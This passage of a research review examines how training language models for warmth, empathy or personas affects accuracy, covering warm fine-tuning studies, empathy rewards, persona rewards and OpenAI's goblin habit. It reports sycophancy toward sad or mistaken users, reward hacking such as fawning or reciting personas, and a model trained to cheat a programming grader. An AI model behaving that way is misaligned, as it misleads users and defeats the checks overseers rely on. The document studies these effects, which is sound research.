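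The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points. The average rise on every task was below 10, so the larger figures presumably describe particular models or questions with extra material added. When the researchers added an expression of sadness to the user's question, the gap between warm and original models grew from 7.4 points to 11.9. It shrank to 5.2 when the user instead expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference.

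The gap also widened when the user suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London". Warm models' error rates were then 11 percentage points higher than those of the original models, and 12.1 points higher if the user also expressed an emotion.

False beliefs may have widened the gap between the warm and original models partly because they also made the original models err more often. In the main regression, warm training multiplied the odds of a wrong answer by about 1.53, which raises an error rate of 20% to 28%, but one of 40% to 51%. However, a multiplier of 1.53 can't produce a gap above 10.6 points at any starting rate, so the 11.9-point gap for sad users suggests that sadness itself made warm training more harmful.

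Reply length explains little of the effect. Warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

The preprint's control was two models trained to give cold replies, which were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The Nature version of the study adds a third, GPT-4o. The cold models again did about as well as the originals or better, and made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of the conditions tested.

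### A control with no change of tone

Shi and colleagues' objection concerns distribution shift, a mismatch between the training data and the test tasks. ShareGPT consists of conversations, often with many turns, while the tests are mostly single exam-style questions. A model fine-tuned on ShareGPT could get worse at exams even if the tone of the replies had not been changed. They therefore wanted a comparison with a model trained on the same conversations with the original replies.

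They rebuilt the dataset, enlarging it to 15,870 conversations, and made three versions. The no-tone version kept ChatGPT's replies unchanged. For the warm version, they rewrote the replies using Ibrahim and colleagues' instructions. The adaptive version varied the tone with the request: direct for facts and code, firm for users' mistakes, professional for medical or legal matters and warm for emotional ones. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on each version, with identical settings.

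| Model | Training | School maths | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | MedQA | Empathy (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | None | 39% | 74% | 66% | 59% | 3.47 |
| | No-tone | 25% | 65% | 64% | 57% | 3.25 |
| | Warm | 41% | 65% | 60% | 56% | 4.28 |
| Qwen3 | None | 83% | 82% | 54% | 66% | 3.95 |
| | No-tone | 84% | 73% | 49% | 63% | 3.04 |
| | Warm | 80% | 76% | 45% | 62% | 4.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 82% | 73% | 49% | 68% | 3.55 |
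| | No-tone | 55% | 70% | 35% | 58% | 3.19 |
| | Warm | 59% | 71% | 44% | 59% | 4.49 |

On TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA, which both studies used, no-tone training lowered scores by an average of 6.3 points across the three models, and warm training lowered them by 5.9. Across the full set of ten tests, excluding the empathy test, the warm models scored higher than the no-tone models in 16 of 30 comparisons, lower in 11 and the same in 3. Fine-tuning these models on ShareGPT therefore lowered accuracy about as much without warmth as with it.

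TriviaQA is a partial exception. Warm training lowered the scores of Llama and Qwen3 by 4 points more than no-tone training did, although it lowered DeepSeek's by 9 points less. Four points is only 20 questions out of 500, and the scoring required an exact match, so a correct answer phrased more chattily could be marked wrong.

### How far the two controls settle the dispute

Shi and colleagues do not discuss the cold control, which is the best evidence against their explanation. The cold models learned from the same conversations as the warm ones, so a mismatch between chats and exam questions should have hurt them too, but it did not, at least on balance.

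The cold control is imperfect because direct, concise replies suit exam questions. Cold training may have improved the models' answers to such questions about as much as the unfamiliar data worsened them. Part of the difference between warm and cold models would then come from the benefit of directness rather than harm from warmth. The GPT-4o comparison is also less controlled than the others, because the researchers had to train the cold version at a lower learning rate to keep it stable.

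The no-tone control avoids the problem of directness, but it does not reproduce the original experiment. Shi and colleagues trained their models on about five times as many conversations as Ibrahim and colleagues' open models had seen when they were tested, and at twice the learning rate. This heavier training would be expected to cause more side effects, and it apparently did. No-tone training cut DeepSeek's score in school mathematics by 27 points and Llama's by 14, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models kept their mathematical ability. The losses in the two studies may therefore have different causes.

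Part of the drop in mathematics scores may not reflect a loss of ability. Shi and colleagues asked for only a number in a fixed format, and giving Llama a long, warm system prompt was enough to raise its score from 39% to 65%. Since the prompt alone changed the score this much, the score probably depends on whether the model works through the problem before it answers.

Model size matters too. All of Shi and colleagues' fine-tuned models had about 8 billion parameters. In the Nature study, general knowledge fell by 8.6 points in the 8-billion-parameter Llama but not in the four larger models. Side effects could therefore explain most of the damage in small models but little in large models.

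The no-tone replies also differ from the warm ones in more than tone. ChatGPT wrote them in 2023 or earlier, and the warm replies are later rewrites of them. If rewriting improved the replies in other ways, those improvements could have offset some of the harm from warmth. A closer control would have the same model paraphrase every reply without changing its tone.

Finally, Ibrahim and colleagues found the largest gaps on questions where the user expressed sadness or included a wrong answer, but Shi and colleagues did not test their no-tone and warm ShareGPT models on such questions. Their sycophancy test asked for opinions on philosophy, politics and language research after the user stated a view. The untrained models already sided with the user at least 93% of the time, so they had little room to get worse. Two of the three factual tests were multiple choice, where a model cannot soften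 a correction.

Distribution shift is therefore enough to explain the losses that Shi and colleagues measured, but probably not all the losses in the Nature study, and especially not the effect of sadness. To settle this, someone would have to train large and small models on neutral paraphrases, warm rewrites and cold rewrites, match the trained models' KL divergence from the original models, and ask them free-text questions with and without expressions of sadness and false beliefs.

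### Matching the tone to the task

If mismatched data caused the losses, training on data closer to the tests should reduce them. Shi and colleagues built a second dataset of 4,803 examples from sources that matched the abilities they were testing. GPT-4o wrote two sets of replies to the same prompts, one warm throughout and the other with a tone chosen for each source. In the second set, replies were direct for mathematics, logic and law (40% of examples), firm for prompts that encouraged agreement (15%), professional for medicine and safety (29%), and warm for emotional support (17%).

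The losses nearly disappeared on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA, where the models trained to be warm throughout lost an average of 0.6 points and the adaptive ones lost 1.9. Training may have helped with MedQA, since the dataset drew on MedQA's training questions, but it included no questions from TruthfulQA or TriviaQA. Evidently, a model can give warm replies without becoming much worse at plain factual questions.

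The experiment does not prove that matching the data to the tests reduced the side effects, because the second dataset was also less than a third of the size of the first, and less training would have reduced them anyway. The researchers could have tested this with either a sample of 4,803 ShareGPT conversations or a no-tone version of the new dataset, but they tried neither.

Training on the consistently warm replies did lower honesty scores on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when pressed to say something false and includes the 125 disinformation prompts that Ibrahim and colleagues used. Scores fell from 50% to 27% in Llama, from 31% to 22% in Qwen3 and from 68% to 55% in DeepSeek. The models trained on adaptive replies scored 42%, 51% and 62%, respectively. Both sets of replies came from the same prompts and the same writer, so the mismatch between training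 data and tests was the same for both. This comparison is more consistent with the view that uniform warmth is harmful than with the paper's title, *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat*.

The firm replies may explain some of that difference, since the adaptive models learned from them to correct people as well as to sound less warm. The ShareGPT results are consistent with this, since the warm models there were somewhat more honest than the no-tone models, and the adaptive models were more honest than both. A model may lose little honesty by learning to sound kind but gain a good deal from examples of disagreement. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest a similar remedy, which is to train on replies that are "warm but honest", such as those of skilled therapists.

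Shi and colleagues also added emotional sentences to factual questions and used them to test Llama, DeepSeek and the versions trained on the second dataset. On the three factual tests, the additions lowered accuracy by about 2 points on average for the consistently warm models and about 1 point for the untrained models, so warm training did not make the models much more sensitive to emotion. Accuracy fell more on medical reasoning, where untrained Llama dropped from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes responded to a medical question with crisis-support resources. Those responses were irrelevant, much like the unneeded advice to seek therapy that Anthropic's over-trained models gave.

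### Warmth from a prompt

Accuracy can fall when a prompt alone makes the model warm, and unsuitable training data cannot explain that loss. When Shi and colleagues used Ibrahim and colleagues' warmth instructions as a system prompt, Llama's accuracy fell from 74% to 58% on TruthfulQA, from 55% to 43% on MedQA and from 43% to 22% on medical reasoning. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 73% to 62% on TriviaQA, though exact-match scoring may account for part of that drop, and by 1 to 2 points on the other two factual tests.

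A different prompt asked for warmth only when the subject was emotional and for directness otherwise. With this prompt, Llama scored 80% on TruthfulQA and 62% on MedQA, and GPT-4o-mini scored 75% on TriviaQA, all slightly higher than with a plain prompt. The conflict between warmth and accuracy thus seems to arise mainly when warmth is required regardless of subject. However, the selective prompt lowered GPT-4o-mini's empathy score in counselling from 3.67 to 3.35, apparently because the model limited its warmth even when warmth was appropriate.

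*FIGS* (2026) tested eight current assistants in multi-turn conversations, with 390 scenarios in which agreeing with the user would be sycophantic and 110 in which the user deserved some validation. By default, the assistants failed between 26% (Grok 4.6) and 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the sycophancy scenarios. A prompt that stressed factual accuracy reduced these failures in every assistant but made them withhold warranted validation. On a smaller set, an accuracy prompt that explicitly allowed warmth still made two of four assistants withhold such validation.

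In *FIGS*, 94% of the sycophantic failures came after the first reply. Both sides of the dispute over warm training measured accuracy mainly on single questions, so they may have missed much of the sycophancy that warm training causes in longer conversations.

### Rewarding empathy with a quality term

Reinforcement learning differs from SFT on warm rewrites because nobody supplies a warm reply with the facts left intact. The model has to find its own way to a high score. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PERM*, designed a reward that makes superficial warmth less profitable. The policy first writes an analysis of the user's situation and then a reply. A judge model gives three scores, each rescaled to between 0 and 1: how well the analysis grasps the user's feelings ($r_{\text{res}}$), how well the reply expresses that understanding ($r_{\text{exp}}$), and how supported the user would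 feel ($r_{\text{rec}}$). The judge also rates the reply's general quality, $q$, which covers clarity, accuracy, repetition and flattery. The reward is

$$r=\frac{3}{\frac{1}{r_{\text{res}}}+\frac{1}{r_{\text{exp}}}+\frac{1}{r_{\text{rec}}}}+w(q-1),$$

with a weight $w$ of 0.5 and a further penalty for very long replies.

The first term is a harmonic mean, which one low score pulls down sharply. A reply that scores 0.9 for both expression and support, but follows an analysis that scores 0.2, gets 0.42, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.67. Stock sympathy therefore receives a lower reward, provided the judge gives the poor analysis a low score. The second term can only lower the reward, so a well-written reply with no empathy gains nothing for its quality.

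The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 3,000 everyday remarks, such as a mother's comment that her baby is asleep and the house is peaceful. The model's overall score on EQ-Bench3, an emotional intelligence test judged by a language model, rose from 60.1 to 66.6 out of 100. Training with a general-purpose reward model instead produced a score of 62.3. In a study, 68 participants preferred the trained model's empathy to the original's 62.5% of the time on everyday remarks, with a margin of error of about 10 points.

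They also varied the weight on quality:

| Weight on quality | Warmth (0–20) | Overall (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.1 | 64.9 |
| 0.1 | 13.0 | 66.2 |
| 0.5 | 12.7 | 66.6 |
| 1.0 | 12.5 | 66.4 |

Without the quality term, the model was warmest and had its lowest overall score. Wang, Zheng and colleagues report that a weak or absent quality term led to fawning replies that did not solve the user's problem, and that the judge's quality ratings fell during training. Even a weight of 0.1 recovered most of the loss while lowering warmth by 0.1 points. The differences among the three positive weights are small enough to be noise. The small drop in warmth suggests that the fawning was mostly reward hacking, since a real conflict between warmth and quality should have reduced warmth more.

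None of these tests measured factual accuracy. The judge rated accuracy as part of quality, but it had no reference answers, and replies to remarks about a sleeping baby require few factual claims.

### Factual recall after an empathy reward

Shi and colleagues' reinforcement-learning experiment addresses that gap. They used the *PERM* code and data to train the same Qwen model with GRPO, with eight sampled replies per prompt and a KL coefficient of 0.01. A different judge, GLM-4-9B, supplied the scores. After 500 steps, they compared the trained model with the original on their full set of tests.

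| Test | Before | After | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy in counselling (1–5) | 3.59 | 3.92 | 367 |
| Factual recall (TriviaQA) | 0.35 | 0.29 | 500 |
| Belief honesty (MASK) | 0.26 | 0.20 | 125 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 0.77 | 0.77 | 790 |
| Medical knowledge (MedQA) | 0.61 | 0.63 | 500 |
| Medical reasoning | 0.36 | 0.35 | 700 |
| School mathematics | 0.87 | 0.87 | 1,319 |
| Logic | 0.50 | 0.51 | 651 |
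| Coding | 0.45 | 0.49 | 164 |
| Safe replies | 0.92 | 0.92 | 700 |
| Not siding with the user's opinion | 0.036 | 0.031 | 900 |

Empathy rose while factual recall and honesty fell, and most other abilities changed little. Shi and colleagues call this a trade-off but describe the experiment, a single run of one model, as preliminary. The fall in honesty was seven or eight prompts, or about one standard error if the two models' answers are treated as independent. The fall in recall was about 30 questions, or two standard errors. These estimates account only for the choice of questions. A second run with another random seed might have given different results, as runs with identical settings did in Soubki and colleagues' experiments.

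The run also had no neutral-reward control, although Shi and colleagues mainly criticized the earlier study for lacking such a control in SFT. Without one, the lower recall could come from the empathy reward or from training on these prompts with any reward. The most direct control would keep the prompts, the length penalty and the quality term, remove the three empathy scores, and train to the same KL divergence. Several runs of each kind would show whether the empathy reward lowered recall.

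A direct conflict between empathy and facts is not the most likely cause of the lost recall. The covariance result describes how a reward changes replies to the contexts used in training, which did not include trivia, so any effect on trivia must have spread through parameters that the model uses for both. The scoring may also have exaggerated the loss, because TriviaQA again required an exact match, while scores on the multiple-choice tests of truthfulness and medical knowledge did not fall. Having a judge mark the free-text answers would show whether the model had forgotten facts or phrased them differently.

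In another respect, the tests may have understated the damage done by training. The system prompt told the model to answer concisely and not to add emotional language, so the results measure the effects of training only when warmth was discouraged. If warmth leads a model to soften or omit corrections, the damage would be easier to see with an ordinary prompt and a sad or mistaken user.

On the three factual tests used in both studies, accuracy fell by an average of 1.3 points with reinforcement learning and 5.9 points with warm SFT on ShareGPT. This agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning disturbs a model's other abilities less than SFT does. But the models and data differed, and two of the three warm SFT models gained more than twice as much empathy, so the comparison cannot show which method gives more warmth for the same loss of accuracy.

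### Rewards from a simulated user's mood

In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a simulated user's mood as the reward. The model talked for up to ten turns with the user, played by the language model DeepSeek-V3, which updated an emotion score from 0 to 100 after every reply. The reward for each conversation was the final score divided by 100. With PPO and an instruction to think before replying, the average score on their benchmark of emotional conversations rose from 13.3 to 79.2, and the share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%.

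The paper reports that the model largely kept its abilities in mathematics and coding. Shi and colleagues' run preserved these too, so testing them is a poor way to detect harm from an empathy reward. The third general test measured how well the model followed instructions. The researchers did not test factual recall or honesty, the two abilities that declined in Shi and colleagues' run.

Models trained without the thinking step tended to settle on safe, generic replies such as "I'm here for you" and "You're not alone". They did so even though the simulated user had a personality, a history and a hidden intention, and could see the whole conversation. Such replies may earn reasonable scores from many different users because they offend nobody.

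The gain in empathy may also be narrower than the benchmark suggests, because the same simulator supplied both the training reward and the final scores. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested the model that the *RLVER* team released on EQ-Bench3, which uses different scenarios and a different scoring scheme. It scored 61.8, against 60.1 for the original Qwen model. The two scales are not directly comparable, but a sixfold rise on one test and a 3% rise on the other suggest that much of what the model learned was how to score well with that simulator.

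## Persona rewards and how rewarded habits spread

Rewards for warmth or empathy push every reply in much the same direction, whereas a persona reward favours replies that fit a written description of the speaker, such as "I am a musician" or "I have a big pet dog". The aim is to keep the character consistent throughout a conversation. Some models trained this way have talked about their persona when users wanted to talk about something else. At OpenAI, a habit that training had rewarded under one personality also appeared in conversations that did not use that personality.

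### Scoring fit with a description

Many persona scorers build on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. *Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (2018) applied the task to chatbots by pairing utterances with persona sentences. The reply "I don't have a car" contradicts the persona sentence "I drive a Honda Civic", while "How was your weekend?" is neutral towards it.

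Two research groups turned these labels into rewards. Let $E_i$ be the probability, according to a classifier, that the reply entails persona sentence $i$, and $C_i$ the probability that it contradicts that sentence. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Persona Consistent Dialogues by Exploiting Natural Language Inference*, used the first reward below. Mesgar, Simpson and Gurevych (2020), in *Improving Factual Consistency Between a Response and Persona Facts*, used the second, in which $n$ is the number of persona sentences and contradictions count double:

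$$R_{\max}=\max_i E_i-\max_i C_i,\qquad R_{\text{mean}}=\frac1n\sum_i E_i-\frac2n\sum_i C_i.$$

Neither formula includes the user's message. Under the first, a reply that restates one persona sentence earns a reward of nearly 1, whatever the user said. Under the second, a reply that restates one of five facts earns about 0.2, and one that restates all five earns about 1.

A neutral reply scores roughly 0 under both rewards, although people often give neutral replies. Both groups used PersonaChat, a collection of conversations in which paired crowdworkers played assigned personas. Even though the task was to reveal the persona, a classifier that Song and colleagues used for evaluation labelled only 48% of human replies as entailing a persona sentence, about 1% as contradicting one, and the rest as neutral. A model that maximises either reward will therefore mention its persona far more often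 than people do.

### Models that recite their persona

When Mesgar and colleagues trained a model on the consistency reward alone, it replied "i fix airplanes" whatever the user asked. To remedy this, they used a weighted sum of four rewards: consistency (0.4), similarity to the user's last message (0.16), fluency (0.22) and avoiding repeated words (0.22). This raised the consistency measure (the percentage of entailments minus the percentage of contradictions) from 9.3 to 13.1. Word overlap with human replies also rose slightly, from 17.1 to 17.8, so the model had not gone back to repeating one reply.

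However, contradictions fell by only 0.07 percentage points. Nearly all the gain came from the model stating persona facts more often, which does little for a user annoyed by the chatbot's contradictions. The study also used the same classifier for the reward and the final measurement.

Song and colleagues evaluated their models with a different classifier from the one used in training. They also tested the two parts of their reward, consistency and naturalness, separately. The naturalness reward came from a second classifier for telling the model's replies from human ones. They measured relevance by comparing the word meanings in each reply with those in the human reply to the same message.

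| Reward | Entailment | Contradiction | Relevance | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 12.1% | 63.8 | 8.2% |
| Consistency | 17.1% | 7.2% | 59.9 | 5.2% |
| Naturalness | 14.0% | 11.3% | 64.8 | 10.8% |
| Both | 19.1% | 5.6% | 66.9 | 12.8% |

The consistency reward alone made replies more consistent but less relevant and less varied. Adding the naturalness reward improved all four measures, including consistency. Replies could therefore stay in persona without becoming less relevant, and the loss in the second row looks like reward hacking.

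The naturalness reward helped relevance even though its classifier did not see the user's message either. This is probably because the researchers kept retraining the classifier on the model's latest replies. Once a model starts saying "i fix airplanes" to everyone, that sentence becomes a sign of machine writing and stops earning the naturalness reward.

A model can also fixate on its persona without discovering a high-scoring phrase itself. In *Building Persona Consistent Dialogue Agents with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Shea and Yu (2023) trained Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot on about 42,000 existing replies. A reply earned +1 if it entailed a persona sentence and −1 if it contradicted one. The researchers had removed the neutral replies, so every rewarded example was about the persona.

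The researchers compared two ways of weighting the examples. GOLD, an existing method, weights each reply by its current probability under the model, so unlikely replies hardly count. Their own method, VaRMI, gives every rewarded reply a weight of 1 and uses the model's probability only for the penalised ones. Ninety people each chatted with one of three versions of the model for at least seven turns, then rated it from 1 to 5.

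| Version | Persona consistency | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.67 | 3.20 |
| GOLD | 4.30 | 2.77 |
| VaRMI | 3.97 | 3.33 |

Several users complained that the GOLD version ignored what they had just said and talked about its persona instead. In one chat, its persona was a Catholic nurse whose favourite food was pizza. When the user asked how often it went to confession, it answered, "Every time i eat pizza." With 30 raters per version, GOLD's loss of quality is only about 1.5 standard errors, but the complaints make the loss more credible.

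VaRMI treats rewarded replies just as imitation training would, so it keeps an anchor like the imitation loss in Niu and Bansal's politeness experiment. The anchor's effect shows in dialogues held out from training, where VaRMI made human replies that fitted the persona more probable, while GOLD made them less probable, along with the contradictory ones. Shea and Yu also doubt that the highest consistency score is the best one, since few people would tell their whole life story in seven turns.

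### Consistency over longer conversations

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to play a therapy patient, a student and a partner in casual chat. Developers use simulated users like these to train and test other systems, but they drift out of character. A simulated patient with depression may be cheerful after a few turns.

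The scorer was a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. It compared each line of dialogue with the persona description $P$ and returned 1 if the two were consistent and 0 if not. For a speaker with $T$ lines $r_1,\dots,r_T$, the consistency score is

$$C=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}J(P,r_t),$$

where $J$ is the judge's verdict. Abdulhai and colleagues defined two further measures, one for contradictions between a speaker's own lines and one based on quiz questions about the persona, but trained only on the first. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on sample conversations and then trained it with PPO. Afterwards, GPT-4o-mini rated the quality of ten conversations for each role.

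| Role | Consistency: original | After SFT | After PPO | Relevance after PPO | Adaptivity after PPO | Informativeness after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 80% | 72% | 72% |
| Student | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 75% | 75% | 55% |
| Patient | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 60% | 40% | 35% |

Reinforcement learning clearly made the student and the patient more consistent. Imitation had already made the chat partner consistent, probably because the sample conversations included some from a Mistral model whose initial score was 0.96.

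The quality ratings cannot show whether training made replies less relevant, because the researchers did not rate the original model in the same way. They compared the two models only on AlpacaEval, a general test of following instructions, where the trained model won 22.5% of comparisons and the original won 22.9%. This suggests that training did little general damage, but AlpacaEval does not measure relevance in conversations with a persona.

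There is reason to suspect a problem, because the judge was given each line without the conversation around it. The same omission led to severe reward hacking in Zhang and colleagues' companion chatbot. This judge checks for contradictions, so a neutral line earns full marks, and the model can score well without reciting its persona by saying things too vague to contradict anything. One sample conversation with a perfect score is with a social-work student who loves to cook. All five of her lines are about food bringing people together, and two begin by thanking her partner for his interest in her story.

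The judge also makes plain mistakes. In another sample, a student who likes to connect ideas across subjects asks about Greek myth and tragedy, and scores only 0.4. The judge marked three lines as contradictions, but its written explanation for each describes the line as fitting the persona. Such errors may be uncommon, since the judge agreed with human raters on 90% of the student lines they checked. Even so, some of the inconsistency that training seemed to remove may have been judge error.

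Consistency can also conflict with realism for the patient, because a person in therapy may change. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may penalise a justified change of mood or opinion. The patient's low adaptivity rating would fit this, although the original model might have scored just as badly.

### OpenAI's goblins

The experiments so far measured behaviour only under the rewarded persona. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a persona reward whose effects spread beyond the persona it was meant for. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", came with a system prompt for a playful, enthusiastic mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". One reward used in reinforcement learning favoured replies that suited this personality.

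After the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time. Mentions of these creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, mostly as metaphors. Replies with the Nerdy personality made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT replies but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many per reply as the rest of ChatGPT.

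The system prompt accounts for part of this concentration, since it asked for playful language. To find out whether training had added to it, OpenAI compared replies generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with replies to the same task that did not. This was the right comparison because only correlations within a context matter for training. The Nerdy reward scored the replies with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

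OpenAI tracked the words during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. The reward applied only with the prompt, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without it. In absolute terms, the rise without the prompt would have been much smaller. For example, if goblins appeared in 1 in 100 replies with the prompt and rose to 3 in 100, and were 78 times rarer without it, they would have gone from 1 in 7,800 to 3 in 7,800 without it.

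The formula for the best policy predicts no rise in the use of "goblin" without the prompt, but a real network shares its parameters across contexts. An update that raised the log-probability of "goblin" by a fixed amount, whatever the system prompt, would increase the word's frequency by roughly the same proportion with and without the prompt, as OpenAI saw.

The habit could then pass from one model to the next. The reward favoured a playful style, and some of the rewarded replies happened to mention goblins, so the model began to mention them more often. OpenAI reused some of its models' samples as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and a model that imitates those samples learns the habit too. The next round of reinforcement learning then starts with a model that already mentions goblins more often.

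Removing the reward at that stage would stop it from adding more goblins, but the next model would still imitate those already in the data. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared suspiciously often, though most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. These fixes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. The Nerdy personality was never available in GPT-5.5, yet the model mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt for Codex, its coding agent, to suppress these mentions.

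### Gaps in OpenAI's account

OpenAI gives no absolute rates in its text, so a 175% rise could take a word from one reply in a million to nearly three in a million, or from one in a hundred to nearly three in a hundred. It reports how often the creature replies scored higher, but not by how much.

OpenAI also did not report any effect on quality. It says that a single "little goblin" could be charming and that the habit did not show up as a drop in test scores. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the goblin replies were less relevant or accurate, or only irritated people who read many of them.

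Like GPT-4o's compliments, a goblin metaphor may please users once and annoy them when repeated, but a scorer that rates one reply at a time rewards repeated uses as much as the first. The overuse is therefore a mild case of reward hacking when the model has the Nerdy prompt. The reward never applied without that prompt, so goblin metaphors in unprompted replies are better described as a side effect of fine-tuning.

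The evidence for the cause is also incomplete. OpenAI did not report a training run without the Nerdy reward, so another reward that gave higher scores to creature words could have contributed to the rise in both conditions. The habit may have spread through shared parameters during reinforcement learning or through the reuse of samples as training data, and OpenAI's account does not separate the two.

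### Why a habit reaches other personas

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation for this kind of spread in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. A chat model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it plays when no system prompt describes another character. They suggest that this default also influences the model's behaviour under every other persona. Training under a persona close to the default would then change something all personas share, so the new habit would appear everywhere. Training under a distant persona could leave the habit confined to that persona.

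To test this, they used SFT to teach two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, four habits: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with users' solutions and cheating on programming tests. They trained each model on each habit under 15 system prompts, which gave 120 fine-tuned models.

Before training, the researchers measured how far each system prompt moved the model from its default persona. They ran the model on 10,000 web texts with the prompt, averaged its internal activations at the last input token, and computed the cosine distance between this average and the one obtained without a system prompt. After training, they measured the habit's narrowness as its rate under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts.

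Habits learned under more distant prompts stayed narrower. The correlation between distance and narrowness averaged 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama, so distance explains very roughly half of the variation in narrowness for Qwen and a third for Llama. Zhao and colleagues recommend using distance to rank training prompts, not to predict how far a particular habit will spread.

They also looked for where a habit is stored by replacing some of a trained model's activations with those of the untrained model. The replacement had the most effect at the system prompt tokens for narrow habits, and at the tokens that open the assistant's turn for broad ones. These opening tokens are the same in every conversation, so one would expect to find something that all personas share there.

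The theory does not fit the goblin case neatly. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it did so in 56% of replies with that prompt and 39% with others. But when they trained it under the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, one of their 15 prompts, the habit stayed with that prompt, appearing at a rate 62 percentage points higher than with the others. Going by this result alone, the goblins should have stayed with the Nerdy personality.

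The disagreement may be partly because OpenAI reports relative growth, whereas narrowness is an absolute difference. Across three of the more distant prompts, goblin training left an average rate of only 0.4% under other prompts. If the untrained model hardly ever mentions goblins, 0.4% could still be a large relative increase.

Earlier training may explain more of the spread. Zhao and colleagues first taught a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then trained it on the same habit under each of the three distant prompts. The rate under other prompts rose from 46% after the first stage to 68% after the second. Without the first stage, training under a distant prompt had added almost nothing outside that prompt. GPT-5.5 may have had a similar history if the goblin examples in its fine-tuning data included ordinary conversations without a persona.

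A later habit could spread more widely even when the first stage taught a different one. After goblin training with no system prompt, the narrowness of later training in agreement fell from 21 points to 7. Later habits also spread more widely after a persona was trained to answer web texts as the default assistant would, though the effect on the goblin habit was smaller. For the Nerdy line, the goblin habit's narrowness fell only from 62 to 51 points, while that of cheating on programming tests fell from 18.5 to about zero.

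These results all come from SFT on replies that showed the habit every time, whereas OpenAI's reward only made the habit more likely. Zhao and colleagues ran one experiment with reinforcement learning, using GRPO to train Qwen on programming problems with a grader it could fool. The training prompt described an expert programmer. After training, the model cheated in 50% of its answers with that prompt, 42% with no system prompt, and 54% with a prompt that told it not to exploit the reward. So a habit learned from a reward can spread fully to other prompts, at least when it raises the reward as much as this one did.

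When the researchers added a KL penalty only to replies under the default prompt, cheating almost disappeared under every prompt they tested. In the SFT experiment, a similar penalty cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 39% to 4.5%. Since the penalty did not apply to those other prompts, this is good evidence that habits spread between prompts partly through the default persona.

### Training on correct answers can weaken a persona

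Rewarding a persona can make replies less relevant, and rewarding correct answers may weaken the persona. *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) examines reinforcement learning in which a program checks whether the final answer is right. Under this reward, a model asked to solve a problem in the character of a young child gains nothing by sounding like one.

They explain the effect by treating each reply as a style plus a line of reasoning. Let $\mu(s)$ be the probability that the reference model solves a problem correctly when it writes in style $s$. The best policy multiplies the probability of correct replies by $e^{1/\beta}$ relative to wrong ones. Adding up all the replies in one style gives

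$$\pi^*(s)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)\left[1-\mu(s)+\mu(s)\,e^{1/\beta}\right].$$

Styles that go with correct answers become more common, but the formula implies a limit on this shift that does not exist for attribute rewards. If a plain style solves the problem 60% of the time and a childlike style 30%, the plain style's odds against the childlike one can at most double, however small $\beta$ is. A persona disappears completely only if the model never answers correctly while using it. The theory therefore predicts a modest loss of persona in most cases.

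Oh and colleagues' first evidence came from comparing published models. A judge found that Llama-3.1-8B sounded more like a kindergartener than Qwen3-32B in 50% of comparisons and less like one in 33%, with the rest tied. Qwen3-32B had received this kind of reinforcement learning and Llama had not, but the two models differ in many other ways.

In a controlled experiment, researchers trained every version from the same starting model. They tested mathematics under 16 personas and measured role-play consistency with the PersonaGym benchmark. Their own method, PerMix-RLVR, still rewarded only correct answers but added a randomly chosen persona to each training problem.

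| Training | Mathematics, average persona | Mathematics, worst persona | Role-play consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 28.6% | 3.19 |
| SFT on solutions | 34.6% | 30.3% | 2.53 |
| Reward for correct answers | 46.8% | 34.0% | 3.06 |
| The same, with personas mixed in | 47.1% | 41.0% | 3.41 |

Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy and slightly lowered consistency in role-play, as predicted. Supervised fine-tuning on solutions lowered consistency five times as much and also reduced mathematical accuracy. Much of the loss in consistency may therefore come from training on problems without personas, rather than from a conflict between character and correctness.

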